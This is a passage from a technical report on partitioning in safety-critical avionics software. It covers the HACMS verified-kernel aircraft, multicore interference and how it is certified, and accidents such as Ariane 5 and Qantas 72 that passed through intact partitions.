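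The helicopter follows a NATO protocol under which a ground station needs level 3 authority to control the camera and level 4 to steer the aircraft. The researchers proved that whenever a navigation command reached the program that passes commands on, the current level was 4. The proof holds for a model in which programs never interrupt each other and a new message overwrites the previous one. It also relies on each program meeting its contract, which engineers have to establish separately, for example by testing.

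### How much of the helicopter was verified

The final helicopter contained software with very different kinds of evidence behind it:

| Part | Evidence or method |
|---|---|
| seL4 on the mission computer | Partial proof for this type of processor |
| Authentication, command checks and flight management on the mission computer | Mostly Ivory, a language that prevents memory errors, plus proofs about some contracts |
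| Camera software and data recorder | Largely the old code, on Linux in virtual machines |
| Flight computer's operating system | VxWorks, a commercial product without a formal proof |
| Flight computer's waypoint control and input/output | Ivory |
| Flight computer's inner control loop | The old C code |

The first row is surprising for a programme famous for its verified kernel, because the proof connecting the design of the helicopter's Intel version of seL4 to its C code still had gaps when Rockwell Collins reported. About half of seL4's code differed between the Intel and Arm versions. The case for the quadcopter was stronger because the researchers had verified the C code for its Arm processor, including support for virtual machines.

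Ivory offers a weaker guarantee than a proof of correctness. It generates C code and is designed to prevent errors such as buffer overflows, but nobody had finished proving that its compiler always prevents them. Ivory also keeps array positions in range by wrapping them around, so a program that tries to read position 12 in a ten-item list reads position 2 instead. This protects the memory, but the program may continue with the wrong value.

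Some faults arose between tools that each worked as intended. In one case, Ivory's generated code treated a buffer as 300 bytes long, but another tool had declared it as 67 bytes. Clearing the buffer overwrote the data next to it and crashed the program. Ivory's checks did not catch this because they relied on Ivory having generated all the code involved.

The flight computer continued to run VxWorks because seL4 did not support its processor. Cofer and colleagues considered this acceptable because the mission computer stood between the flight computer and the outside world. The quadcopter's flight computer could not isolate programs because its processor had no memory protection. It ran eChronos, a small operating system whose scheduling the researchers had proved correct on a model, and relied on Ivory to prevent its programs from corrupting each other's memory. Both aircraft therefore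 relied partly on the separation between their two computers for protection.

### What the attackers could and could not do

After Phase 1, the Red Team could not break into the quadcopter remotely. This was a large improvement, but it does not show how much isolation contributed, because the researchers had also added authentication and rewritten most of the software. Authentication alone would have stopped some of the original attacks, and nobody built a third version with authentication and ordinary software for comparison.

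The Phase 2 test is more informative because the researchers gave the Red Team administrator access to the Linux partition on each aircraft, so the attackers no longer had to get past the authentication. Fisher and colleagues report that after six weeks the team could neither leave the partition nor disrupt the vehicles' operation. During a quadcopter flight, the attackers destroyed the camera application without affecting any flight-critical function. This is good evidence that the boundary worked against people who knew the design and were already inside the partition.

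The best-known demonstration was a helicopter flight in February 2017, with a safety pilot on board. Klein and colleagues write that the Red Team had full control of the camera's virtual machine but could not affect the safe operation of the aircraft, and that the pilot never touched the controls. Rockwell Collins describes two planned attacks, which tested different kinds of protection.

In one, malicious software from a maintenance device entered the data recorder's partition and tried to disable the camera. The attack had worked against the old software, but seL4 now confined it to that partition. In the other, Boeing simulated a compromised camera by changing its software to report a false position outside the permitted area. The helicopter was set to circle the point the camera was aimed at, so the false position would have drawn it over the boundary.

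A geofence stopped the second attack, which isolation could not stop because the camera software was allowed to send positions. This new component compared the helicopter's actual position and speed with the boundary and made the helicopter circle inside the permitted area before it could leave. The flight is therefore better evidence for partitioning combined with a separate safety check than for partitioning alone.

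The flight was also a rehearsed demonstration, so the six-week assessments are better evidence of security. The Red Team found no exploitable vulnerabilities in the re-engineered parts of either aircraft. According to the team's final report, quoted by Cofer and colleagues, the vehicles resisted most attacks "to a degree rarely seen even in hardened, fielded systems".

Failing to find a flaw in six weeks does not prove that none exists. The quadcopter's kernel must already have contained the seL4 defect disclosed in 2026, although the Linux partition may not have had the capabilities to trigger it.

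### Limits of the method

Klein and colleagues say that their approach suits properties that the architecture can enforce alone or with the help of a few small trusted programs. One example is the requirement that only authenticated commands reach the flight computer. The approach cannot ensure that a camera correctly identifies people on the ground, because that depends on everything the recognition software does, and isolating the software does not correct its errors. The benefits also shrink if a property depends on many trusted components or very large ones, or if the architecture changes while the system is running.

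The security requirements did not cover radio jamming, which no software on the aircraft could prevent, so the researchers promised only that the aircraft would act on authorised commands that reached it. They also treated every command from an authorised user as legitimate, even one that would destroy the aircraft, because they did not want to restrict what a military operator could do. An attacker who stole an authorised user's identity would therefore defeat the protection.

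The evidence for timing was weaker than the evidence for memory separation. Rockwell Collins reports a limit of 1 millisecond for any kernel operation, but the analysis was for an older processor and did not guarantee the same limit on the aircraft's processors. The researchers could not find a scheduling analysis tool they trusted for the quadcopter's many irregular events. Both aircraft performed well in flight tests, and the helicopter's safety pilot noticed no difference in handling, but these results do not establish worst-case timing.

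### Whether it cost less than testing

Klein and colleagues conclude that engineers can now build some high-assurance systems quickly and at a lower cost than traditional testing. As in the earlier cost model, a retrofit saves money if the savings from leaving most of the old code unchanged exceed the cost of isolating it.

But Klein and colleagues do not report how many of the mission computer's 87,000 lines of code Boeing rebuilt, what the retrofit cost, or what testing a comparable system would have cost, so their claim remains unsupported.

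Integration seems to have taken substantial effort. According to Rockwell Collins, integration problems took up several person-months in total. The worst involved drivers, including one on the quadcopter that failed only under heavy load. Diagnosing and fixing that fault took at least a person-month, and the team finished just two weeks before the Phase 2 demonstration. The helicopter flew under an experimental licence, so the project did not have to certify the new software for ordinary use.

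Fisher and colleagues, who managed the programme, suggest more cautiously that redirecting some certification effort to verification could improve quality and "potentially" reduce cost.

There is better evidence that ordinary engineers can use the method. Boeing's engineers did most of the work on the helicopter, and some came from its defence business rather than its research division. But the project's final report acknowledges the researchers' "unstinting support", and Galois, the company that created Ivory, helped write the authentication and command-checking programs. A manufacturer without that help would probably need more time.

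### After HACMS

In Phase 3, the researchers began studying whether the tools could help other military projects, including ground robots, self-driving conversions for transport vehicles, ship control systems and satellites. Every study produced a report on which tools might be useful, and some included a trial on part of the system. These trials show interest beyond the two aircraft, but they are much weaker evidence than the Red Team's assessments. Fisher adds that the programme's success led Congress to direct the Department of Defense to study the HACMS methods.

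DARPA continued this line of work in two later programmes. Cyber Assured Systems Engineering (CASE) developed tools for designing resistance to attack into a system's architecture. PROVERS, which followed in the 2020s, aims to let engineers without training in formal methods produce proofs and keep them up to date as the software changes. If it succeeds, manufacturers would depend less on the expert support that Boeing had.

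## How multicore processors weakened separation in time, 2010 to 2026

On a single-core processor with a fixed schedule, only one program runs at a time, so flight control has the memory, buses and caches almost to itself while it runs. Girbal, Gracia Pérez and colleagues (2015), in *A Complete Toolchain for an Interference-Free Deployment of Avionic Applications*, point out that for decades this made it enough to partition the core. That is not enough on a multicore processor, because several cores run different programs at the same time and share much of the other hardware.

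Avionics makers had limited choice about adopting multicore processors. *Measuring the Impact of Interference Channels on Multicore Avionics* (VanderLeest and Thompson, 2020) explains that power limits stopped clock speeds from rising much further after the early 2000s, so chip makers added cores instead. Wind River's *Mitigation of interference in MC processors* (2024) lists the difficulty of buying fast single-core processors as one reason for switching.

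### Interference from inside a program's own window

When two cores request data from memory at once, the hardware serves one and makes the other wait, without involving the kernel. One program can therefore delay another even when both run within their time windows and use only their own memory. Engineers call a property of the hardware or software platform that allows this an interference channel.

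Some channels are hard to spot, including those through the small private cache that each core usually has. If two cores hold copies of the same data and one changes it, the hardware has to mark the copy in the other core's cache as invalid. VanderLeest and Thompson also describe a program that fits entirely in a shared cache and never uses main memory when engineers test it alone. On the aircraft, a program on another core may push the first program's data out of the cache, making it depend on main memory.

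### Measured slowdowns

In *Multi-core Interference-Sensitive WCET Analysis Leveraging Runtime Resource Capacity Enforcement* (2013), Nowotsch, Paulitsch and colleagues tested the P4080, an eight-core processor from Freescale, a long-standing supplier of avionics chips. They used benchmark programs that behave like real avionics software. One took 1,071 ms alone and 2,876 ms, or 2.7 times as long, when other benchmarks ran on the other seven cores. The caches were off, so the programs used main memory more than they normally would.

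A single memory access usually slows down much more than a whole program, because the program also spends time calculating. Agrawal, Fohler and colleagues report Airbus's measurements for the same chip in *Contention-Aware Dynamic Memory Bandwidth Isolation With Predictability in COTS Multicores*. The longest access took 34 nanoseconds with one core active and 839 nanoseconds with eight, about 25 times as long.

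The slowdown also depends on what other programs are running. *The Importance of Worst-Case Memory Contention Analysis for Heterogeneous SoCs* (2023) reports tests on the Xilinx ZU9EG, a chip with four main cores and programmable circuitry. The slowdown was 1.3 times with a commonly used stress program but reached 12 times with more disruptive memory traffic.

Löfwenmark and Nadjm-Tehrani (2016), in *Understanding Shared Memory Bank Access Interference in Multi-Core Avionics*, ran four avionics-related programs on an NXP T4240. The most demanding program had to finish within 16.67 ms and took 16.62 ms, whether it ran alone or beside the other three. When they replaced the other three with programs that used memory heavily, it missed its deadline. It had only 0.05 ms to spare, so even a small slowdown would have made it late. Still, the result shows that testing a program beside well-behaved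 ones can miss this interference, and partitioning has to work even when another program is faulty.

### A missed deadline with every partition intact

Suppose flight control has a 5 ms window on one core of the P4080 and needs 2 ms when it runs alone. The other seven cores run other partitions, and flight control slows down as much as the benchmark did:

1. At 0 ms, flight control starts. The other programs are also running, each in its own window and its own memory.
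2. Flight control's memory accesses have to wait for theirs, so its 2 ms of work now takes 2 × 2,876/1,071 = 5.4 ms.
3. At 5 ms, the timer returns control to the kernel. Flight control has done only 93% of its work and has not sent its command to the actuators.

The kernel has enforced every window and memory boundary correctly. A larger window would help, but the size needed depends on what the other programs do. At the Xilinx chip's worst slowdown factor, flight control would need a 24 ms window.

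### The defences and their costs

The simplest defence is to switch off all the cores but one. This restores the single-core guarantee and gives up all the extra performance.

Another approach is to give one partition the whole chip during its window. Other partitions then cannot interfere with it, but any cores the partition does not use stand idle. If the partition spreads its work over several cores, its own tasks can still delay each other.

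Girbal and colleagues propose a less wasteful version for chips whose cores have private memories. Each task copies its data into its core's private memory, calculates there, and then copies out the results. Tasks on different cores can calculate at the same time, but only one core may copy at a time. Developers must fit the code and data into the private memory and manage the copying explicitly, which makes old programs harder to reuse.

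Cache colouring divides a shared cache between partitions. A memory address determines which part of the cache can hold its data, so the operating system can give each partition only addresses that map to its own part. Löfwenmark and Nadjm-Tehrani used a hardware feature with a similar effect to split a 2,048-kilobyte cache equally between four cores. No core could then push out another's data, but each had only 512 kilobytes. A program that needs more has to use main memory more often. Cores also still have to wait for one another to use main memory.

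Memory-bandwidth limits shorten that queue. Each core has a counter that tracks its program's memory accesses, and when the program reaches its limit, the kernel suspends it until its next period. In Nowotsch and colleagues' test, limits on the other seven cores reduced the benchmark's time from 2,876 to 2,230 ms. In the flight control example, the 2 ms of work would take 4.2 ms and fit in the window. However, the kernel had to suspend the programs on four of the other cores.

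Fixed limits on memory bandwidth can leave little for other cores. Agrawal and colleagues studied a Level C program that warns helicopter pilots about terrain. Three of its eight partitions used memory so heavily that preserving their timing would have required reserving all the bandwidth available to a single active core. The researchers therefore varied the limits from millisecond to millisecond, so that a second core could run when the terrain program needed less memory bandwidth.

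Even then, a second core may add no memory capacity that engineers can rely on. Using the longest access times observed on the P4080, Agrawal and colleagues allowed 29,268 memory accesses per millisecond with one core active, but only 7,317 per core with two active, which halves the total. On the dual-core P5020, the total stayed almost the same, so the choice of processor makes a large difference.

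### Calculating a bound that includes interference

Engineers also need a worst-case execution time (WCET) that allows for the remaining delays. The simplest safe method assumes every memory access takes as long as it would with all the cores competing. Nowotsch and colleagues developed a less pessimistic method that relies on bandwidth limits.

In their example, four programs on four cores may make at most 80, 110, 170 and 250 memory accesses. Let *d*ₙ be the longest time an access can take when *n* cores compete. In the worst case, the last program's first 80 accesses collide with all three of its neighbours. The first neighbour has then reached its limit, so the next 30 accesses collide with only two, and so on. The time for all 250 accesses is at most:

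80*d*₄ + 30*d*₃ + 60*d*₂ + 80*d*₁

With the access times measured on the P4080 (463, 244, 164 and 41 processor cycles), this comes to 57,480 cycles. Using the longest time for every access would give 115,750 cycles. The kernel enforces limits on how many accesses the other programs may make, so engineers need to know only those limits, not what the programs do.

This method reduced the bounds for the eight benchmarks by up to 75%, but they were still very long. The single-core bounds add up to 18.6 seconds, so one core could run all eight programs in turn within that time. When the programs ran in parallel on eight cores, the longest bound was 41.8 seconds. The analysis could therefore guarantee an earlier finish on one core than on eight. Nowotsch and colleagues attribute the large figures to their prototype model of the processor, and switching off the caches also inflated them. But Löfwenmark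 and Nadjm-Tehrani also warned that pessimistic analysis could cancel out the added capacity of extra cores. Their calculated bound for the most demanding program was 21.2 ms, well over its deadline, although the program met the deadline in all 1,800 measurements alongside its ordinary neighbours.

### Time protection

Shared hardware can leak secrets as well as cause delays, because a program can infer what another is doing from how long its own memory accesses take. On his blog, Heiser discusses GoFetch, a 2024 attack on Apple's M1 chips, which try to fetch data before a program asks for it. By observing the effect on a shared cache, an attacker could work out another program's encryption key.

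Heiser's group developed a general defence called time protection. The operating system divides the shared parts of the processor between programs where it can, as cache colouring does. Programs take turns using any part it cannot divide, such as a core's private cache, and the operating system resets that part between turns so that its state does not depend on what the previous program did.

The group could not do this completely on current processors because they have no operation that resets everything the system cannot divide. Researchers at ETH Zurich added such an instruction, fence.t, to an open-source RISC-V processor. Heiser says this was easy and required few resources, which suggests that the obstacle is chip makers' priorities rather than the engineering.

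A reset would also help in avionics, where one program's leftover cache contents can slow the next. But it would not stop two cores from competing for memory at the same moment, so an aircraft would still need bandwidth limits or a schedule that prevents their memory accesses from overlapping in time.

### What the authorities ask for

Rapita Systems notes that DO-178C, DO-297 and ARINC 653 were all written assuming a single core. An international group of certification authorities published a position paper on multicore processors, CAST-32, in 2014 and revised it as CAST-32A in 2016. Aviation Today's *EASA and FAA to Issue Further Guidance on Multicore Certification This Year* (2020) reports that EASA meanwhile applied a standard set of review questions to projects with two or more active cores. EASA then published formal guidance in *AMC 20-193 Use of multi-core processors* (2022), as did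 the FAA in *Use of Multi-Core Processors* (AC 20-193, 2024). Green Hills Software's *AC 20-193 Overview* describes the two as substantially identical. Both set out an acceptable way to comply with the rules, and an applicant can propose another.

The guidance applies when at least two cores are active and the chip or any program on it is Level A, B or C. At Levels A and B, the applicant has to:

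- identify the exact processor, the active cores, the software and the plan for sharing resources;
- document the processor settings that let the system meet its timing requirements;
- find the interference channels that could affect the software, and verify the defence against each;
- show that the programs' combined demands never exceed what the chip can supply;
- verify that every program works and finishes in time with all the software running, and test the exchange of data between programs;
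- detect failures inside the chip and contain their effects, if necessary with a separate "safety net" outside it.

Level C software is exempt from the requirements on combined demand and on failures inside the chip. Applicants may also skip the interference analysis if nothing on the chip is above Level C and the safety assessment does not require robust partitioning, but they then have to test all the programs together.

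The guidance does not cover systems that move programs between cores during operation. It also leaves out simultaneous multithreading, in which one core runs several programs at once, because the authorities and industry have too little experience with it.

### How robust partitioning reduces the work

An applicant who shows that the platform has robust partitioning may test each program and determine its worst-case execution time (WCET) separately. Robust partitioning in time means that no partition uses more than its allotted time on its core, whether the other cores are idle or all busy. Programs may still slow each other down, as long as each one stays within its allotted time. This standard is closer to what Rushby's slides called safe protection than to strict protection.

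Without robust partitioning, an applicant can still test a program separately after showing that interference with it is under control. Otherwise, the applicant has to test it on the real chip with all the final software running. The difference matters most when something changes. If a new version of the maintenance program makes twice as many memory accesses, flight control's evidence remains valid as long as the kernel limits those accesses and the new version stays within the limit. Without a limit, the engineers have to establish flight control's WCET again, and they lose the saving on changes that justified much of partitioning's cost.

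To find out how well partitioning works, VanderLeest and Thompson use stress programs that each put a heavy load on one shared resource:

1. Run a stress program alone and record how long it takes.
2. Run it again with similar programs on the other cores. If it does not slow down, a real program that uses the resource less should not slow down either.
3. Measure which shared resources the real program uses.
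4. Run the real program beside stress programs for those resources, and record its longest time.

They treat that time as an upper bound because they expect the stress programs to interfere at least as much as any real program could. The Xilinx results are a reason not to rely on this, and the researchers who measured them warned that worse patterns of memory traffic might exist. VanderLeest and Thompson, whose employer, Rapita Systems, sells such tests, admit that showing that the list of channels is complete takes human judgement and independent review.

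Delays from different channels may also combine. Suppose one channel adds 5% to a program's running time and another adds 7%. The right allowance is 7% if the channels use entirely separate paths, but it may be 12% or more if they share a bus.

### Approvals and current practice

Authorities have approved equipment with several active cores. ASDNews' *Collins Aerospace Receives First-Ever FAA Approval to Increase Cockpit Processing Power* (2024) reports the approval of a cockpit display that can use all its cores at once for software of every assurance level. Collins calls this the first FAA approval of a fully enabled multicore processor, and says the display provides 75% more capability than traditional single-core processors. The approval shows that a manufacturer can produce the necessary evidence, but Collins does not say how much that cost.

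Suppliers still regard interference as a serious obstacle. In 2026, Microchip's *Supporting Certified Avionics in the Multicore Era* called achieving predictable behaviour with shared resources "a fundamental certification risk". Mathematical proof has not removed the obstacle, since seL4's proofs apply only when it runs on a single core.

### Evidence about hardware that its users cannot inspect

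Certifying the core of a multicore system requires evidence about how the chip handles competing requests. The avionics maker did not design the chip and often cannot find out how it does this. Nowotsch and colleagues had to treat the P4080's internal network as a black box. They explain that chip makers usually keep such details secret for competitive reasons. Agrawal and colleagues could not get a model of the chip from its maker either. The FAA considers simulations of these proprietary mechanisms less likely to reveal errors than tests on the real chip.

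The tests depend partly on the chip's performance counters. VanderLeest and Thompson warn that chip makers provide these mainly for debugging and rarely test them properly, so counters often count the wrong events or none. Bandwidth limits rely on similar counters. If a counter misses some of a program's memory accesses, the kernel suspends the program too late, so the counter is part of the trusted computing base for timing.

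In the earlier cost model, the evidence about the chip adds a cost *H* that does not depend on the number of lines in the kernel:

saving = (*a* − *b*)(1 − *p*)*N* − *aK* − *H*

Projects that share a kernel can split its cost, *aK*, but *H*, the cost of evidence about the chip, applies to a particular chip and its settings. Suppose four projects share the kernel in the earlier example, so that each pays 5,000 units for it, but each uses a different chip and has to spend 10,000 units on evidence about that chip. Each project then spends 15,000 units on isolation, and partitioning breaks even when 85% of the software is critical, compared with 95% without the chip evidence. The 10,000 units are invented, but a manufacturer that replaces its processor does have to produce new interference evidence, even if it keeps the same kernel and programs.

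## Hazards that pass through intact partitions: interactions and shared data

A partition protects a program's memory and processor time, but it cannot ensure that a permitted message is true, as the false camera position on the HACMS helicopter showed. Two programs can also disturb each other even when both work as specified. Giving each program its own computer prevents neither problem, so some of the clearest examples come from systems built that way.

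### Ariane 5 and the misread diagnostic data

On 4 June 1996, the first Ariane 5 rocket broke up about 40 seconds after its flight sequence began. Lions (1996), in *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure*, gives the findings of the inquiry board he chaired. The rocket had two identical units that measured its orientation and movement, one active and one on standby. The active unit sent its measurements to the main computer, which steered the rocket by swivelling the engine nozzles. The board established this sequence:

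1. Software for aligning the units before launch kept running after lift-off, when its results were useless. The older Ariane 4 had needed this so that the launch team could quickly restart a countdown that stopped at the last moment.
2. The software converted a number related to horizontal velocity into a 16-bit integer, which cannot exceed 32,767. Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times as fast as Ariane 4, and the number no longer fitted.
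3. The conversion caused an error. Under the specification, a unit that detected any such error had to report it and shut down its processor. The standby unit did so first, and the active unit followed within a tenth of a second.
4. The main computer interpreted the active unit's diagnostic data as flight data, and swivelled the nozzles to correct a deviation that had not occurred.
5. The rocket veered sharply, and aerodynamic forces broke it apart.

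The measuring units and the main computer were separate machines, and nothing overwrote the main computer's memory or took its processor time. Even partitioning that met Rushby's Gold Standard would have let the diagnostic data through, because the main computer was supposed to receive data from the unit that sent it.

Partitioning inside the measuring units might have helped. If the alignment software had run in its own partition, each unit could have stopped that partition and kept measuring. The board recommended confining errors to the task that caused them, where feasible. But the engineers would also have had to change the specification, which required the whole unit to shut down after an error. They had designed for random hardware faults, which an identical backup can handle, but a design error affects both the unit and its backup.

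Clearly marking the diagnostic data as invalid would have prevented the false correction but not the loss of the rocket, which Lions considers inevitable once both units had stopped.

The engineers had found seven variables that could cause this kind of error but protected only four, to keep the processor's workload below 80%. They reasoned that the other three were physically limited or had a large safety margin, but for the horizontal velocity variable this was true only on Ariane 4. The project partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the units' requirements, so the supplier did not test for it. Full-flight simulations used software models in place of the real units, partly because the engineers considered the units fully qualified. The board saw "a definite risk" in relying on the units' separate qualification or earlier use. Reusing an accepted avionics component under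 DO-297 carries the same risk.

### Qantas flight 72 and the second false reading

On 7 October 2008, an Airbus A330 cruising at 37,000 feet suddenly pitched nose down and threw people against the ceiling. At least 110 of the 303 passengers and nine of the 12 crew were injured. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) published its official investigation as *In-flight upset* (2011).

The accident began when one of the A330's three air data units started sending brief false values for the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. If this angle is too high, the wing can stall, so the flight control computers automatically lower the nose. The ATSB thinks the unit probably attached the value of one measurement to the label of another. The unit did not flag the false values as invalid.

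The flight control computers processed the readings as follows:

1. If all three units agreed, the computers used the average of units 1 and 2.
2. If unit 1 or unit 2 differed significantly from the other two, the computers used the previous value for 1.2 seconds.
3. After 1.2 seconds, they accepted the next values from units 1 and 2.

This procedure filtered out almost all the false readings, but it failed if a second one was present 1.2 seconds after the first began. When that happened, a false reading of 50.6° entered the average. The average was 26°, so the other reading must have been only a degree or two. The computers then commanded the elevators to move 10° nose down.

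The air data units and the flight control computers were separate machines, and the other two air data units kept working normally. The flight control software ran as its designers intended, and it had to meet the highest level of DO-178A, the standard at the time. Isolation did not stop the faulty unit from sending the false value or the flight control computers from accepting it, and assurance at the highest level had not exposed the flaw in the procedure.

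Airbus used the middle of the three values for most other measurements. The middle value stays close to the truth if only one unit is wrong. But the positions of the angle-of-attack sensors caused aerodynamic problems, so Airbus averaged the values from two of them instead. It introduced the flawed procedure while correcting another problem it had found in flight tests.

In its safety assessment, Airbus had recognised that a false high angle could pitch the aircraft down, but it missed the sequence of readings that could make this happen. The maker of the air data unit had not listed repeated false values among the unit's possible failures. Airbus assumed that the procedure could handle any fault in a single unit, but the ATSB found no evidence that anyone had formally stated this assumption.

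The pitch-down was the only one of its kind in more than 28 million flight hours. That rate was within the certification range for a hazardous failure, so the accident does not show that Airbus missed the numerical target. A rare sequence of messages can still injure many people on an aircraft that meets the target.

### Old data on the Boeing 787's network

A message can also be dangerous because it is old. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (March 2020) required airlines to turn their 787s off and back on at set intervals, because after 51 days of continuous power the aircraft's Common Core System could lose the function that checks the age of messages. If a network switch also failed, the pilots' displays could present old data as current.

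The FAA said the possible consequences included misleading attitude, altitude, airspeed and engine readings, and called several of the resulting scenarios potentially catastrophic. The airspeed error could coincide with the loss of the stall or overspeed warning. A report of the problem prompted the directive, which mentions no accident.

Partitions would still protect the display program's memory and processor time in this situation, but the program would show the wrong airspeed. Sharing also widened the hazard, because losing one check affected several kinds of flight-critical data on both pilots' displays. The age check is therefore part of the trusted computing base for the property "the pilots see the current airspeed".

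### Two correct functions that disturb each other

In many airliners the autothrottle controls speed by changing engine thrust, while the autopilot controls the flight path by raising or lowering the nose. Rushby uses these functions as an example of harmful separation, because each affects what the other is trying to control. Suppose a gust slows the aircraft:

1. The autothrottle adds thrust to regain speed, and the aircraft starts to climb.
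2. The autopilot lowers the nose to hold altitude, which makes the aircraft go faster still.
3. The autothrottle reduces thrust, the aircraft sinks, and the autopilot raises the nose again.

Rushby quotes the engineer Lambregts, who wrote that every pilot knew this problem and that turbulence could make the ride unacceptable. On some older Boeing 747s, the remedy was to switch the autopilot to a mode that only held altitude. Manufacturers of newer aircraft reduced the problem to an acceptable level in cruise, partly by making the autothrottle respond more weakly, but the solution was difficult and costly to develop.

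In this example, neither function has failed or sent a false message. The two interact through the aircraft's motion, which no kernel controls. Separation is part of the cause. Rushby says closely linked controls ended up in different boxes, with nothing to coordinate them, by historical accident. He hoped that shared computers would let designers reorganise the functions. If designers only moved the existing programs into separate partitions, the programs would still disturb each other.

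### Leveson's argument and STPA

Engineers have traditionally looked for hazards by asking what might fail. In fault tree analysis, they start from a dangerous event and work back to the combinations of failures and other factors that could cause it. In failure mode and effects analysis, they start from each component and work out what would happen if it failed in a particular way. Neither method leads naturally to the autopilot and autothrottle problem, in which no component fails.

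Nancy Leveson argues that safety is a property of the whole system, because whether a component behaves safely depends on what surrounds it. For example, the Ariane alignment software was harmless on Ariane 4 but led to the loss of the first Ariane 5. Her accident model, STAMP (system-theoretic accident modelling and processes), treats safety as a control problem. As the ATSB summarises it, accidents happen when a system does not adequately manage component failures, outside disturbances or harmful interactions between components.

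STPA (system-theoretic process analysis) is the hazard analysis based on this model. Analysts first ask how each control action could be unsafe. The method gives four possibilities, illustrated here with the automatic command to lower the nose:

| How the action can be unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| It is missing, or nothing carries it out | The wing is close to stalling, and the computer gives no command |
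| It is given when it creates a hazard | The computer gives the command in normal cruise |
| It comes too early, too late or out of order | The command comes after the wing has stalled |
| It stops too soon | The command ends before the wing has recovered |

Analysts then draw the control loop, which here includes the computer, the elevators, the aircraft and the sensors. They use a general list of causes to work out how each unsafe action could happen. A diagram showing the autopilot and the autothrottle acting on the same aircraft would make their conflict fairly easy to see.

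The Qantas accident is a harder test for STPA because Airbus had already recognised the unsafe action and its general cause, a false high angle. STPA would have led analysts to the same action and cause, but they would still have had to notice what happened at the end of the 1.2 seconds.

Evidence that STPA finds more hazards was limited when the ATSB reviewed it in 2011. In some early results it identified more hazardous scenarios than a fault-tree approach, but engineers had not yet applied or evaluated it widely. The number of scenarios is also a weak measure, because a longer list may include duplicates or events that cannot occur. The analysts' skill complicates any comparison too. The ATSB cites NASA research in which safety engineers often produced substantially different fault trees for the same system. A convincing study would give several equally trained teams the same design and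 the same amount of time, then compare their results with faults discovered later.

The ATSB also considered automated methods, in which a computer searches a model of the system for combinations of failures that break a safety requirement. It thought these would probably have missed the Qantas flaw too, because at that time they handled only fairly simple kinds of failure, and probably couldn't handle two false values a specific time apart.

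### Rushby's modular certification

*Modular Certification* (Rushby, 2001) accepts that certifying a system's parts separately generally cannot establish that the system is safe, because safety is a property of the whole. Its example is Concorde's tyres. In normal use they interact with the aircraft through the wheels and through heat, but a disintegrating tyre can pierce the fuel tanks in the wings, a hazard that an engineer studying the tyre alone would not find.

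He thought a narrower version could work for software, because partitioning blocks the software equivalent of flying debris. A faulty program can then affect another only by sending it bad data or doing its own job badly. Engineers can therefore certify each program against a contract of assumptions and guarantees, like those the HACMS researchers wrote for the helicopter.

Computer scientists normally use such contracts to show that a system works when every part works. Certification also requires showing that nothing goes badly wrong when parts fail, so Rushby added guarantees for abnormal conditions. A thrust reverser, for example, may use data from the engine controller, but it must behave safely if the data stops or becomes corrupt.

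This invented example shows what such guarantees might look like for airspeed:

| Level | What the air data program guarantees | What the display guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (normal) | An accurate, current airspeed | It shows that airspeed |
| 1 | An accurate, current airspeed or an error message | It shows that airspeed or a warning |
| 2 | Nothing, so it may send any value | It shows a warning unless a separate source agrees |

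Engineers have to establish three properties for each program. It must perform its function safely under every combination of faults they have specified. It must deliver at least one of its guarantees. And its failures must not set off a chain of worsening failures in other programs. Let *f* be the severity of the program's own internal fault, and let *g*₁ to *g*ₙ be the levels its neighbours deliver. The third property then requires:

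level delivered ≤ max(*f*, *g*₁, …, *g*ₙ)

If the air data program falls to level 1, the display may also fall to level 1, but no further. The display's fall must not then cause the air data program to fall to level 2.

Rushby argues that a function can still guarantee something after one of its programs fails, because it can have several parts that fail independently. If an engine controller's software fails, for example, a mechanical backup might still shut the engine down safely. When a function's parts share a computer, these guarantees depend on partitioning to keep the parts independent.

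The reasoning can also be circular. If program A is safe assuming B is, and B is safe assuming A is, both could be unsafe. Rushby pointed to a sound rule for ordinary assumptions and guarantees, but he left practical trials and the mathematics of the abnormal levels for future work. His 2001 report therefore proposes the method without evidence of how much certification effort it saves.

### Input checks, diverse sources and system-level assessment

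Designers can implement some of these guarantees with simple checks. The ATSB suggests three that could have prevented the Qantas flaw or reduced its effect: limiting how fast the angle may change, rejecting values outside a plausible range, and comparing the angle with the aircraft's pitch. A program can also set a stored value to zero after reading it, then check at the next read whether a new value has arrived. This would not detect an old message that arrives late; for that, the program needs the time when the sender created the data.

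Each check adds critical code, which can itself contain errors. Limiting the rate of change, for example, might delay the response to a real stall. Range checks also cannot detect a wrong but plausible value, such as an airspeed that was correct a minute ago.

A second source can expose a plausible wrong value if it does not share the first source's fault. Ariane's second unit did share it. In October 2020, the FAA published another directive on the 787, to correct software deficiencies in its flight control modules. According to one report, all three modules might reset simultaneously after 22 days of continuous power. On the Qantas flight, two good sources were available, but the procedure for combining them with the bad one failed. Independent sources therefore help only if the logic that compares them is also correct.

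Engineers use system-level assessment to decide which checks and sources a system needs. Two guidelines from the standards body SAE, ARP4754 and ARP4761, describe how to develop aircraft systems and assess their safety. After classifying the failure conditions, engineers examine whether the proposed design can meet the resulting safety requirements, and later whether the finished system does. Under ARP4754, they should also state their assumptions, tell the people who need to know about them, and support each assumption with an analysis, a test, a standard or established practice.

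That addresses a weakness in both the Ariane and the Airbus projects, but recording an assumption does not test it. The ATSB doubted that a formal statement would have led Airbus to do any more analysis. It thought engineers could probably have found the flaw by systematically examining how the procedure handled every type of input, especially when it switched between normal operation and the 1.2-second hold. This would be very hard for a whole flight control system, but more feasible for a small change or a safety-critical function.

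### The effect on the cost of partitioning

The earlier cost model can include this work. Let *C* be the number of channels through which other programs can affect critical ones, and let *I* be the average cost of specifying, checking and testing one channel. Then:

saving = (*a* − *b*)(1 − *p*)*N* − *aK* − *H* − *CI*

In the example with 10% critical code, partitioning saved 70,000 units before counting any evidence about the chip. Forty channels at 500 units each would take 20,000 units, as much as the kernel, and reduce the saving to 50,000, while 140 channels would eliminate it. These figures are again invented, but they show why designers should keep the channels into critical programs few and simple.

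A channel takes more work to check if the receiving program cannot detect errors in the data. When such an error could be catastrophic and no independent source is available, the sending program belongs in the certified core. Raising a 10,000-line program to the top level takes 10,000 units of effort in this model, 20 times as much as checking an average channel. A maintenance program that only receives data from critical functions adds little effort. An autopilot and an autothrottle add much more, because engineers have to analyse their combined effect on the aircraft however well the kernel separates them.

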